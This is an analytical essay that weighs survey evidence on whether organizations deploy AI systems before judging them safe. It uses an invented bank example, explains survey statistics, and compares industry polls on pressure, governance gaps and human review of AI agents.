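# Do organizations deploy AI systems before they judge them safe? The survey evidence and its limits

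## What it means to deploy an AI system before judging it safe

An organization deploys an AI system when it puts the system into real use, by customers or by its own staff. Before then, somebody usually forms a view on whether the system is safe enough. That view is the organization's readiness judgment, whether it is formal (a risk committee signs a form) or informal (an engineer tries the system for a week and has doubts). Early deployment means deploying the system while the readiness judgment is negative or before anyone has made one.

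Several companies that sell security or monitoring software for AI have published surveys that seem to show that early deployment is normal. In TrendAI's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision makers had "felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns". In *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them*, written for the software company Monte Carlo, Sekuj (2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought their organization had deployed AI agents faster than their teams felt fully prepared to support. AI agents are systems that take actions, such as changing records, rather than only producing text.

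Neither percentage measures how often organizations deploy AI systems early, because a manager can feel pressure to approve a system and still refuse, and a team can feel unprepared to support a system that passed every safety test. Headlines about such surveys tend to merge four claims: people felt pressure, controls were incomplete, someone judged a system unsafe, and the organization released it anyway. An organization has knowingly deployed early only if the last two are both true, and readers can seldom tell from a single percentage which of the four claims respondents had in mind.

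### Conditions for a true case

A system counts as deployed only if it has been in real use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of teams that build AI agents, uses "production" for systems that their intended users work with in live operation, and treats pilots separately. The study collected 306 survey responses and analyzed only the 86 that explicitly reported a system in production or in a pilot, so people who build AI can't be assumed to have deployed it. The distinction also matters in US government data. Of the 3,611 systems that federal agencies reported for 2025, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reworking of the official data, counts 1,040 as deployed, 440 as pilots and 1,479 as not yet deployed.

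Someone responsible must also have had a safety criterion, or at least an opinion on whether the system was safe. Without this condition, any AI feature that nobody thought worth assessing, such as a tool that suggests meeting times, would count as an early deployment. Each organization sets its own criterion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, because this depends on the use and the organization. Two firms could therefore release the same product on the same day, with only one of them deploying it early. Many firms may have no written criterion. In Monte Carlo's survey, only 46% of engineers and architects and 58% of leaders said their organization had documented, agreed criteria for when an agent is ready.

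An organization deploys an AI system before judging it safe if, at release, it has either judged the system not safe or made no judgment. Safety judgments come in grades. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a scoring scheme for agents with four results: blocked, not ready, ready with caveats, and ready. Certain failures, such as a critical safety failure or missing compliance evidence, block release whatever the average score. A yes-or-no survey question doesn't offer "ready with caveats" as an answer, so respondents have to report that result as either safe or not safe.

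Finally, the organization must have released the system, and what counts is its judgment at the time of release. If engineers discover a dangerous fault a month after launch, the organization may have tested badly, but it did not deploy against its own judgment. For the same reason, early deployment is different from harmful deployment. A system can hurt people even though everyone judged it safe, or run for years without an accident after the safety staff rejected it.

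### Five situations at one bank

Surveys on this subject mix at least five situations, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A bank plans to introduce a customer-service agent that answers messages, looks up accounts and refunds fees of up to $50. Under the bank's rules, the agent may go live only if it reveals another customer's data in at most 1 in 10,000 test conversations, and the head of risk decides whether it has met that standard.

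An organization can deploy an AI system that it knows is unsafe. Suppose a bank's AI agent leaks data in 40 of 10,000 test conversations, and the head of risk writes that it must not go live. The head of retail banking launches it anyway because a rival bank launched one the week before. This is an override, a decision to deploy against a stated safety objection.

The bank buys the agent from a supplier whose brochure lists impressive scores, then launches it on schedule without anyone running the 10,000 test conversations.

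**Tested, with open concerns.** The agent leaks nothing, but it misstates the fee for repaying a mortgage early in 3% of the conversations on that subject. The head of risk routes mortgage questions to human staff, signs a note accepting any remaining errors, and approves the launch. According to NIST's *Manage*, a companion guide to the framework, an organization can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, and should document whatever risk remains. The bank has mitigated most of this risk and accepted the rest.

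The agent passes its tests and the head of risk approves it, but the bank's general AI policy is still a draft and the auditors do not yet receive the record of the agent's refunds. This is a governance gap, meaning that the bank has started using AI before finishing its policies and controls.

**Staff may be unprepared.** An AI agent can pass its tests and have working controls while the call-center staff who take over difficult conversations have had no training and the night-shift engineers don't know how to trace an error. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), which deals with AI in public services, treats institutional readiness as separate from the quality of the model. Institutional readiness includes qualified reviewers, workable routines and operator training. According to the paper, these issues often come up only after a pilot has begun, when turning back is politically difficult.

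Now suppose that a survey researcher asks people at the bank: "Did you deploy before you were ready?"

| Situation | Likely answer | Early deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be unsafe | "Yes" from the head of risk, perhaps "no" from the head of retail | Yes |
| Never tested | Either; "no" is easy to say when nobody has looked for a fault | Yes, because the judgment is missing |
| Tested, with open concerns | Either, depending on how the respondent understands "ready" | No, because an authorized person accepted the risk before release |
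| Controls incomplete | "Yes" from an auditor or a security officer | Not unless the missing control was part of the release criterion |
| Staff unprepared | "Yes" from the engineers and the call center | Not unless staff training was part of the release criterion |

All five can lead to a "yes", but only two are early deployments under the bank's current rules. If 64 of 100 banks answered "yes", anywhere from none to all of those 64 could have deployed early. Some of the other 36 may also have done so, since a bank that never tested its agent may sincerely answer "no".

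The release in the example would be harder to classify if the bank's rules allowed the head of retail to accept a risk over the head of risk's objection, and the head of retail did so in writing before the launch. The release would then be both an override and a risk acceptance. Whether it would also be an early deployment depends on who had the final say on safety under the bank's rules, which an outsider may be unable to find out.

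### What each kind of evidence observes

A survey records which of the offered answers a respondent chose, while an interview records a practitioner's own account of events and lets the interviewer ask what "ready" meant. Academic knowledge of how companies handle AI risks rests mainly on interviews. Of the 161 studies of practitioners reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys, with an average of about 200. Samples that small can show how an override happens inside a company, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often overrides happen.

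Government records contain agencies' own accounts of their systems. US agencies designated 445 of their reported systems as high-impact, which means they must test them before deployment, but the inventory has no statement on testing for 318 of these. The site's compilers don't count a blank as a "no", because an agency that left the field empty has not denied testing the system. It may not have tested the system, or it may have tested it and not filed the results.

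Incident databases are public collections of reported AI failures, and their entries are allegations of harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that the database's editors do not independently settle every factual claim. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that a risk has to materialize in some way before it meets the definition of an incident. If the bank launched its leaking agent and no customer noticed, the database would have no record of it.

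AI developers describe their tests and the risks they knew about mainly in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. A system card is more direct evidence of whether the developer judged the model ready than most other public evidence, but the developer decides what goes into it.

### Samples, panels and margins of error

Most of the numbers in this debate come from surveys, so some survey terms need defining. The population is the whole group a researcher wants to learn about, such as every bank in a country. The sample is the part of that group that answers. The sampling frame is the list the researcher draws the sample from, such as the regulator's register of licensed banks. If the researcher picks 200 names from the register at random, every bank has a known chance of selection, and statisticians call the result a probability sample.

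Many commercial surveys instead use opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a reward. Bailey and Brick (2024) point out in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, a US government brief, that an opt-in panel has no sampling frame. The participants choose themselves, and quotas for age or sex do not undo this. Recruitment can be casual. In *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) recounts asking one panel company what it meant by recruiting "by invitation" and learning that a banner advertisement on social media counted.

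Payment also attracts people who answer carelessly or dishonestly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a Pew Research Center test with 11,114 opt-in respondents in the United States. The questionnaire asked about four things that practically nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, and 18% said "yes" to at least one. On 15 other yes-or-no questions, 7% said "yes" to ten or more, and removing everyone who had failed a trap question cut that share to 1%. These errors lean toward "yes", so a question like "did you deploy before you were ready?" would collect false "yes" answers from such people. Pew surveyed the general public, however, and the rate of false answers among business executives could be higher or lower.

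The margin of error describes how far a sample's result may differ from the population's through the luck of the draw. If 58% of a random sample give some answer and the margin is 3 percentage points, the true figure probably lies between 55% and 61%. "Probably" has an exact meaning here: if the researcher repeated the draw 100 times, the result would fall within the margin about 95 times. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives the answer, the margin is roughly

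1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is widest when p is one half. A sample of 1,000 then has a margin of about 3 points, and a subgroup of 200 within it has a margin of about 7. Adding people narrows the margin less as the sample grows. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), an explainer by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, notes that going from 1,000 people to 2,000 removes only about one point. By the same formula, a random sample of 3,700 people, the size of TrendAI's survey, would have a margin of 1.6 points, and one of 260, the size of Monte Carlo's, would have a margin of about 6.

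The margin of error formula assumes a random sample. AAPOR states that the margin does not apply to opt-in surveys and that reporting one for them is misleading. The margin also doesn't cover error from the wording of a question, so even a perfect random sample of banks would not distinguish the five situations. Probability surveys have problems too. Bailey, in his half of the government brief, observes that some well-known political polls get answers from only 1% or 2% of the people they contact, and argues that those who answer are no longer strictly a random sample. Brick, in the other half, replies in effect that such surveys have still shown fairly small biases in practice.

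### Three positions

People who accept all of these cautions still disagree about what organizations do. Some think early deployment is common and that decision makers see the risk, but competitors or impatient colleagues pressure them to deploy anyway. Rachel Jin, who heads TrendAI, argues that organizations are aware of the risks but lack the conditions to manage them. If this view is right, memos, interviews and leaked documents should contain many objections that were raised before a launch and failed to stop it.

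A second position is that most organizations hold back by keeping systems in pilots, restricting what an agent may do, or canceling the project, and that surveys do not capture this because their questions are about pressure and worry. Delays and cancellations for stated safety reasons would support this position. A large number of unreleased systems would not be enough, since they may just be unfinished.

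The third position is that organizations often release AI with known problems, and that doing so is frequently deliberate and defensible. Two of its premises come from NIST: trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, and laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use. If some faults show up only among real customers, a limited release under close watch may be the most careful way to find them. Waiting has drawbacks too, and Sekuj declines to argue for a slowdown even after reporting that two-thirds of organizations moved faster than their teams were ready for. But NIST advises that deployment should stop where severe harm is occurring or imminent. The position also depends on the decision having been deliberate. At the bank, that would mean a note, dated before the launch, that names the mortgage errors and is signed by someone entitled to accept them.

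## The case that organizations knowingly deploy too early

According to this position, early deployment is common, and the people who approve it usually know the risk. Executives commit to an AI system because rivals have one or their own departments want it. Security staff hear about the decision afterwards, when they can only react. Some employees also use tools that nobody has approved, known as shadow AI. Rachel Jin of TrendAI describes the result as AI embedded in critical systems without the controls needed to manage it safely. Managers need not be ignorant or careless to approve early deployment. Shadow AI Watch (2026), a website about unapproved and poorly governed AI, argues that the pressure to deploy is not irrational, because falling behind on AI is also a strategic risk in many sectors.

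Five surveys published in 2026 supply most of the evidence. They asked different people about different parts of this story.

### Pressure on the people who approve AI

TrendAI commissioned Sapio Research to survey 3,700 business and IT decision makers and published the results on March 25, 2026. The respondents came from 23 countries, according to TrendAI's Australian release, *Organisations overlook AI risk as governance fails to keep up* (2026). In the survey, 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns, and one in seven described those concerns as "extreme" but overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. The smaller figure matters more to the case that organizations knowingly deploy too early, because those respondents reported both a serious concern and a decision to go ahead.

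The "one in seven" figure is also harder to interpret. If it refers to all respondents, about 530 people reported an extreme concern that somebody overrode. If it refers only to those who had felt pressured, the number is about 350, or just under 10% of the sample. It is also unclear who overrode the concerns. TrendAI writes in its American release that the concerns were "overridden", but in another version that the respondents were "overriding them". TechRadar's *These are the biggest risks businesses see around using AI* follows the second reading and reports that these people still approved deployment. The respondents may have been the objectors on the first reading, but on the second they were the people who went ahead. Both would be overrides if the systems then went live.

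TrendAI's results for single countries look similar. In Australia, 19% of respondents called the concerns extreme but overridden. Agarwal (2026), in *TrendAI flags rising AI adoption risks*, reports that nearly 80% of the 200 respondents in India had felt pressured. Context.ph's *Organizations push ahead with AI despite risks* reports that, among 200 respondents in the Philippines, 67% of IT leaders and 72% of business leaders had felt pressured. One country's business culture or regulator is therefore unlikely to explain the global figure. But these results all come from one survey, so a fault in its questionnaire would affect every country's results.

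A second survey identifies chief executives as one source of the pressure. IBM's Institute for Business Value and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in the first quarter of 2026. As CIO Dive (2026) reports, four in five felt pressure from their chief executive to carry out AI transformations, and only 11% felt prepared for the scale of agent deployment they expected over the next year. Seventy percent said teams in their organization were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track. This last result is better evidence that organizations deploy too early than that they do so knowingly. An IT department can't judge the safety of a system it doesn't know about, so nobody may have judged whether the system was ready.

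### Reports from the people who build agents

Monte Carlo's survey, published in April 2026, covered 260 people at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Overall, 64% said their organization had deployed agents faster than their teams felt fully prepared to support, and among software developers and engineers the figure was 75%. Sekuj divides the respondents into builders (engineers and architects) and leaders (directors up to top executives). Nearly half of the builders already ran agents in full production and another 39% in limited production, so most of them were describing systems in real use.

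The survey then asked builders about the consequences. Of those who said they had deployed too fast for their teams:

- 63% had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they weren't aware of,
- 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes,
- 70% expected to significantly rebuild systems they had already released.

Sekuj also gives the same figures, 63% and 70%, for another group, builders whose engineering team alone is responsible for an agent's failures. The match could be a coincidence, or one of the attributions may be a mistake.

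If the figures are right, they are the survey's best evidence that deploying quickly caused problems. A bank that lets an agent look up accounts would want to know before launch which records the agent can open. Many of these builders found out after launch, and builders in general learned of failures more often from customer complaints (52%) than from any automatic alarm. The builders knew that their teams were not ready, but they did not know what the agents would do, and they probably did not know at release about the faults that engineers discovered later.

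Monte Carlo's result concerned only readiness to support AI agents, but press reports make it sound broader. Knowles (2026), in *Survey finds firms deploy AI agents before ready*, writes that 64% of leaders and engineers said their organizations put agents into use before they felt ready.

### Whether anyone can stop the system

A company that releases AI with known faults can limit the damage if it can switch the system off quickly. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, asked about this in its 2026 poll, which drew more than 3,400 responses worldwide from specialists in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. In the preview that ISACA (2026) released at the RSA Conference in March, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do so within an hour, and 7% said it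 would take longer.

Other answers support the same conclusion. Only 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution. 20% did not know how humans oversee AI decisions at their organization, and 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. ISACA also reports, in its summary of the full poll, that only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI.

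"I don't know" is weaker evidence than "we can't", because a privacy officer may have no idea how fast the operations team could shut off a chatbot, even if that team does it every month. The 12% figure is stronger evidence because it concerns a process that auditors and security staff would normally have seen, though some respondents may not have known about it either. ISACA's poll also found evidence of improvement, with the share of organizations that have a formal AI policy rising from 28% to 38% in a year.

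For *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 people directly involved in their companies' AI work, from directors to top executives. The survey ran between August and September 2025 and covered 24 countries and six industries. Only 21% of respondents said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. In a separate article, Deloitte says mature governance includes limits on which decisions an agent may make without human approval, monitoring that flags unusual behavior as it happens, and records of everything the agent did. It also argues against skipping these guardrails to save time, since adding oversight later is likely to be slower and more expensive.

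Deloitte compares the 21% of companies with mature governance to a forecast that 74% will use agents at least moderately within two years. Only 23% did so at the time of the survey, so most of the gap between use and governance was forecast rather than current. The companies with mature governance were not necessarily the ones using agents at that level. Shadow AI Watch infers from Deloitte's data that governance is immature in 79% of deployments like those Deloitte describes, but Deloitte counted companies, not deployments, and about three-quarters of those companies used agents minimally or not at all.

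Deloitte also held 15 interviews, which come closer to actual events. Some leaders were learning that AI models had gone into production without formal oversight or monitoring. One discovered that the company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running. In these cases, the organization may not have judged whether the systems were ready before releasing them. The teams that released the models knew they had not asked anyone, but the leaders found out late, so whether the company deployed "knowingly" depends on whose knowledge counts.

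### Bypassing governance to meet a deadline

The survey that comes closest to an admission is the EY AI Risk and Governance Survey, which EY, another large accounting and consulting firm, published on September 15 (EY 2026; Jackson and McLain 2026, *AI governance has entered its next phase*). It covered 202 senior decision makers at US public companies valued at more than $1 billion (Neely 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Nearly all the companies (98%) had a formal AI governance policy, and 91% were piloting or deploying agents. Of that 91%, Neely writes, 47% acknowledged that somebody had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline, and 36% had already had an AI incident with material negative effects. About half had not updated their governance for the particular risks of agents.

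Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, describes the 47% as a share of AI decision makers, without limiting it to companies that use agents. The difference is small, since 47% of the whole sample of 202 is about 95 people and 47% of the narrower group is about 86. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, giving a range of 40% to 54%.

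The EY result supports this position more strongly than the others because it shows that companies gave in to the pressure, bypassing their own processes to meet deadlines. The high share of companies with policies is also evidence against a milder explanation, that organizations are still writing their rules. TrendAI's Australian results fit this pattern. Australian organizations were much more likely than the global sample to have comprehensive AI policies (64% against 38%), yet a larger share of Australian respondents said AI was advancing faster than they could secure it (68% against 57%).

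The bypassed process may have had nothing to do with safety, because "governance" can also cover matters such as purchasing. At the invented bank from the previous section, a manager who skipped the 10,000 test conversations would be deploying early, but one who skipped only the form on which the purchasing department compares suppliers' prices would not.

Another EY result suggests that skipping reviews has consequences. Among companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, in which someone checks that the system and its controls work as intended, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. A company that skips the review to save time has therefore probably missed problems too. This inference is reasonable but loose, because the 92% includes any company that found a problem, even if it found only one in twenty reviews. Companies may also choose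 their riskiest systems for review.

### The argument from agreement

Each of these results has an obvious weakness, but defenders of the position reply that the results agree despite having different weaknesses. Intelligibberish's *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026), an article on a small website, argues that the individual numbers are harder to dismiss because executives, technical governance staff and IT decision makers all report similar trouble. Shadow AI Watch similarly presents TrendAI and Deloitte together as two large, independent surveys covering nearly 7,000 leaders in total.

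The argument is right that several worrying surveys can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a survey is twice as likely to produce a worrying result if early deployment is common as if it is rare. For someone who began with even odds, one such result raises the probability that early deployment is common from 50% to 67%. Five such results with independent errors double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. If one shared error produced all five results, however, the other four add nothing and the probability stays at 67%.

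The surveys' agreement is therefore stronger evidence if they are independent of one another. Their differences in respondents and timing count in favor of independence. ISACA polled specialists in audit and security, Monte Carlo included the engineers who build agents, and EY polled senior decision makers at large public companies. Deloitte's survey was conducted in the summer of 2025 and EY's more than a year later. But the surveys may share biases, since sponsors with a commercial interest in AI controls may favor questions about missing controls, and online surveys may attract the same kinds of careless respondent.

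Newer surveys report similar numbers. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision makers. Over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in how their organizations approve and control it. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision makers for the software company SAS, in which nearly 90% said agents played some part in decisions and 66% said they trusted such agents. People often use a tool they don't fully trust and check its work, so the difference between these two figures does not mean that a quarter of organizations use agents they think unsafe.

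Before counting the surveys as agreeing, it helps to see which of the four claims from the previous section each main result supports.

| Result | Pressure | Incomplete controls | Judged unsafe | Released anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI: 67% felt pressured to approve AI | Yes | No | Some concern | Not stated |
| TrendAI: one in seven had "extreme" concerns, overridden | Yes | No | Probably | Probably |
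| Monte Carlo: 64% deployed faster than teams felt prepared to support | No | Staff unprepared | No | Yes |
| ISACA: 56% don't know how fast they could halt AI | No | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Deloitte: 21% have mature governance for agents | No | Yes | No | Not stated |
| EY: 47% bypassed governance to meet a deadline | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Probably |

The surveys agree most that organizations use AI before their controls and staff are ready. The claim that organizations released systems despite someone judging them unsafe depends heavily on TrendAI's one-in-seven figure, with some support from EY. Five surveys on related subjects support this claim less strongly than five surveys directly about it would.

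The results could describe successive stages of one process, in which pressure leads companies to skip reviews, skipped reviews leave controls incomplete, and incidents follow. This is probably true at some companies. A survey would have to ask the same people about every stage to show that it is typical, because a manager in TrendAI's sample who felt pressure may work at a company that never skipped a review.

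Careless retelling also makes the surveys seem to agree more closely than they do. Grant Thornton (2026), an accounting and advisory firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 US business leaders and found that 78% were not fully confident their organization could pass an outside audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Intelligibberish reports this as 78% being unable to pass one. It also says TrendAI's respondents approved AI "they knew had security problems", but TrendAI wrote only of concerns.

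### Admissions, and who makes them

Another argument is that people seldom admit fault without cause. A senior manager gains little by reporting that her company bypassed its own rules, and others in her position may keep quiet. On this reasoning, the true share is higher than the reported one.

The argument works well for EY's respondents, who as senior decision makers presumably bear some responsibility for the rules. It is weaker for the developers in Monte Carlo's survey. A developer who says that the organization moved too fast is often criticizing a timetable that her superiors set, so her answer may be accurate but is hardly an admission of her own fault. The same applies to managers who felt pressured, since the pressure came from someone else. Reporting concerns can even make a respondent look conscientious.

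Defenders add that the people closest to the systems report more trouble, as one would expect if bad news often fails to reach senior leaders. In Monte Carlo's survey, 75% of developers and engineers reported moving too fast, against 64% of all respondents. The gap between them and everyone else must be wider than 11 points, because the 64% includes the developers. If they made up half of the sample, the figure for the rest would be 53%. Senior leaders' own experience also did not fully justify their confidence. Although 82% said they had clear authority to intervene, 50% had already discovered an agent accessing data or systems they didn't know about.

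TrendAI's results only partly support the claim that people nearer the system see more early deployment. In India, slightly more IT decision makers than business decision makers thought AI was advancing faster than organizations could secure it (81% against 77%). In the Philippines, business leaders more often felt pressured to approve AI. Differences of four or five points within samples of 200 could easily be chance, so neither result is strong evidence. The claim relies mainly on one survey of 260 people. It also assumes that developers know more than their leaders about the release decision, but a leader may know of a risk review that the developers never saw.

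### What would have to be true

This position is correct only if the reported worries were about particular systems at the time of release. A security chief can have strong concerns about AI in general and still consider her company's chatbot safe. The systems must also have gone live, but "approve" in TrendAI's result could mean approving a budget or a pilot, and EY's 91% includes companies that had only piloted agents.

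An organization knowingly deployed too early only if the decision maker had heard the objection or knew that nobody had done the safety assessment. Otherwise it deployed early without the decision maker knowing, which is a different failure from the one Jin describes. The concern must also have been unresolved at launch. An "extreme" concern in January doesn't rule out a safe launch in June, because someone with the authority may have fixed the fault, restricted the system or accepted the remaining risk by then.

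Finally, the practice would have to be common, and here the unit matters. EY's 47% is a share of companies in which a bypass happened at least once. Suppose that every company releases the same number of AI systems, n, and bypasses governance for each with the same independent probability, q. The share of companies with at least one bypass is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each company has released 63 systems, a bypass rate of 1% per release is enough to produce the 47%. If each has released ten, the rate would have to be about 6%. Some companies probably bypass their rules often, while others never do. But nearly half of companies could admit to a bypass even if companies followed their own process for the great majority of releases.

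## The case that organizations hold back or release early on purpose

Someone who doubts that organizations routinely deploy AI they think is unsafe can argue that most hold back, or that those releasing AI with unsolved problems often do so deliberately and for good reason. These arguments need different evidence, because we can't excuse a careless company on the grounds that many others are cautious, or infer from a good argument for releasing in stages how many companies release that way.

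### Trusting agents with minor work

In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, the magazine's sponsored-research unit, surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey. Only 6% of the leaders fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes on their own, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*. Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised uses or noncore processes. Kulp (2025), in *'But is that real work?*, adds that 8% did not trust agents with business operations at all. Workato's chief information officer told Kulp that many agents in use did simple jobs such as creating IT tickets.

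If organizations do what these leaders said, many of the agents in use can do little damage. For example, a bank could let its agent explain opening hours and draft refunds for a clerk to confirm. The agent could still make mistakes, but it couldn't pay out the money.

However, the question was about trust, and a leader can distrust an agent and still put it into a core process. People who argue that organizations knowingly deploy early claim that this happens. The survey's answers about deployment are more useful. Nine percent of organizations had fully deployed agentic AI, half were piloting or exploring it, and 10% had considered it and decided not to go ahead. That 10%, about 60 organizations, is the survey's closest figure to a count of cancellations, but a company can drop a project because of cost rather than safety.

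Only 12%, or about 72 organizations, said their risk and governance controls were fully in place. About 54 had fully deployed agents. Based on these percentages alone, all of the full deployers could have had complete controls, or none of them.

Agents have also spread since July 2025. In McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*), 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. Most respondents in both groups did not report scaling agents, though in small companies the reason may be a lack of money or staff rather than a lack of confidence.

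*Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) summarizes the findings of *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study of teams that build agents. Reliability was the developers' main difficulty, and they mostly dealt with it by limiting what their agents did. About 68% of the agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in. This is better evidence of restraint than a statement about trust, because it describes how the systems were built. The motive may have been commercial, since an agent that goes wrong after 15 steps is a poor product even if it endangers nobody. But a short run also limits how much an agent can do wrong before someone checks it.

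### Fewer plans to remove human review

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed its readers and panel members in June, July and August 2026. It asked whether their organizations would let an autonomous agent make a code or system change in production based on automated tests alone. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that 75% of organizations with autonomous agents already allowed this or were building toward it in July, compared with 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

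The samples were small. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the July results, gives 108 respondents for that month. August had 140, of whom 16% deployed no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. If both had been random samples, the margin of error for the difference between them would be

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂).

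p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages, written as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. With 108 and 118 people, the margin is 12 percentage points, or about 13 if a sixth of July's respondents also had no agents. A fall of 19 points is larger than either margin, so chance differences between the samples would be unlikely to explain it.

The samples weren't random, though, and two different groups of volunteers can differ for other reasons. Plumb checks one of these, the share of respondents with the final say on AI purchases, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. Among these buyers, the share allowing unreviewed changes or building toward them also fell, from 88% to 61%. The larger share of buyers can't explain the overall fall, because buyers were more willing than other respondents to remove human review in both months. With July's mix of respondents, August's figure would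 have been about 55%.

Another result suggests that the July and August surveys may have reached different sets of companies. Reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, and companies seldom change their testing tools that fast.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports the answers of all 157 respondents to the June survey. Comparing them with the answers of all 140 respondents in August helps to show whether July was unusual.

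| Changes to production without human review | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow them for some low-risk agents | 34% | 27% |
| Building toward them within 12 months | 33% | 20% |
| Rule them out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |
| Other answers, including no autonomous agents | about 12% | 18% |

Most of the fall was in the share of organizations building toward unreviewed changes, which dropped 13 points, more than the margin of error for samples of this size. The share already allowing them fell 7 points, which is within that margin. It is also unclear how unusual July was, because the June figure depends on how many organizations in that month's "other" group had autonomous agents. If none did, 75% of organizations with agents already favored unreviewed changes in June, the same as in July. If all did, the June figure was 66%, and the fall from June to August was only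 10 points, which could be due to chance.

Some organizations with AI agents probably became less willing to remove human review during the summer, though the size of the change is uncertain and Plumb notes that the data does not establish a cause. Renascence had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same series a month earlier, reading the July results as evidence that companies were hurrying to take people out of deployment decisions even after an AI failure.

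VentureBeat also asked only about what an agent may do once it is in use, not about whether it was deployed too early. An organization could require human approval of every code change and still run an agent that nobody assessed before launch.

### Slower for other reasons

Executives also report delays. Between April and June 2026, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI. This study was separate from the one about pressure from chief executives. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed "AI-driven action". If controls delay three-quarters of organizations, at least some safety staff must hear about systems before launch.

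However, "AI-driven action" could mean the release of a new system or a price change recommended by a system already in use. A delay also doesn't show that the concern behind it was resolved. The same company could delay one project for months and rush another past its reviewers, so the 75% figure is compatible with EY's finding that 47% of companies with agents had bypassed governance to meet a deadline.

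EY's *C-suites Prioritize AI Trust and Data Control Over Deployment Speed* (2026) presents a more reassuring result from the sixth wave of its US AI Pulse Survey, dated December 8. According to EY, top executives are willing to take on extra costs and deploy AI more slowly if this protects their company's own data, keeps autonomous systems under control and makes them less reliant on one vendor. Only three months earlier, EY had announced that autonomous AI use was outpacing oversight.

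The two announcements come from different surveys, and both could be true. Leaders can be willing to accept a slower rollout while their companies still miss their own checks. How many launches the leaders postponed, and why, would be a better test than their stated willingness. Of the three reasons in EY's summary, governing autonomous systems is the closest to safety. Protecting proprietary data is partly about security, and a company that uses several vendors may mainly want a better price.

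Cost can also slow organizations down. In the previous wave of the same series, which EY published in July as *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026), most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach because of token costs, the fees that AI providers charge for the text a model reads and writes. In counts of deployed systems, a company that cuts back its agents to save money would look the same as one that cuts back because it is worried.

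In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a more general reason to expect slow deployment. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on the capability of the models. A bank that wants an agent to handle refunds has to rewrite procedures, retrain clerks and decide who is responsible for mistakes, even if the model improves.

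If they are right, AI can improve very quickly while companies deploy it more slowly. But their argument is about how quickly AI affects society, and it doesn't imply that the systems companies release have passed a safety review. Slow organizational change could even make early deployment more likely, if a company buys an agent in a week but needs a year to train the people who supervise it.

The best evidence that organizations hold AI systems back on purpose would be named cases in which one did so and gave safety as the reason. For example, OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 because it had fallen short in alignment tests. Surveys of companies that use AI rarely cover such cases.

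### Releasing a system in order to learn about it

The argument for deliberate early release is that research and testing can't predict every way people will use or abuse a system. AI developers call the practice iterative deployment. They release a system to a few people, watch what happens, fix or withdraw it, and then release it more widely. OpenAI made this argument in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), where it described learning from real use as a critical part of making later systems safer. It presented this as an addition to testing, and wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release.

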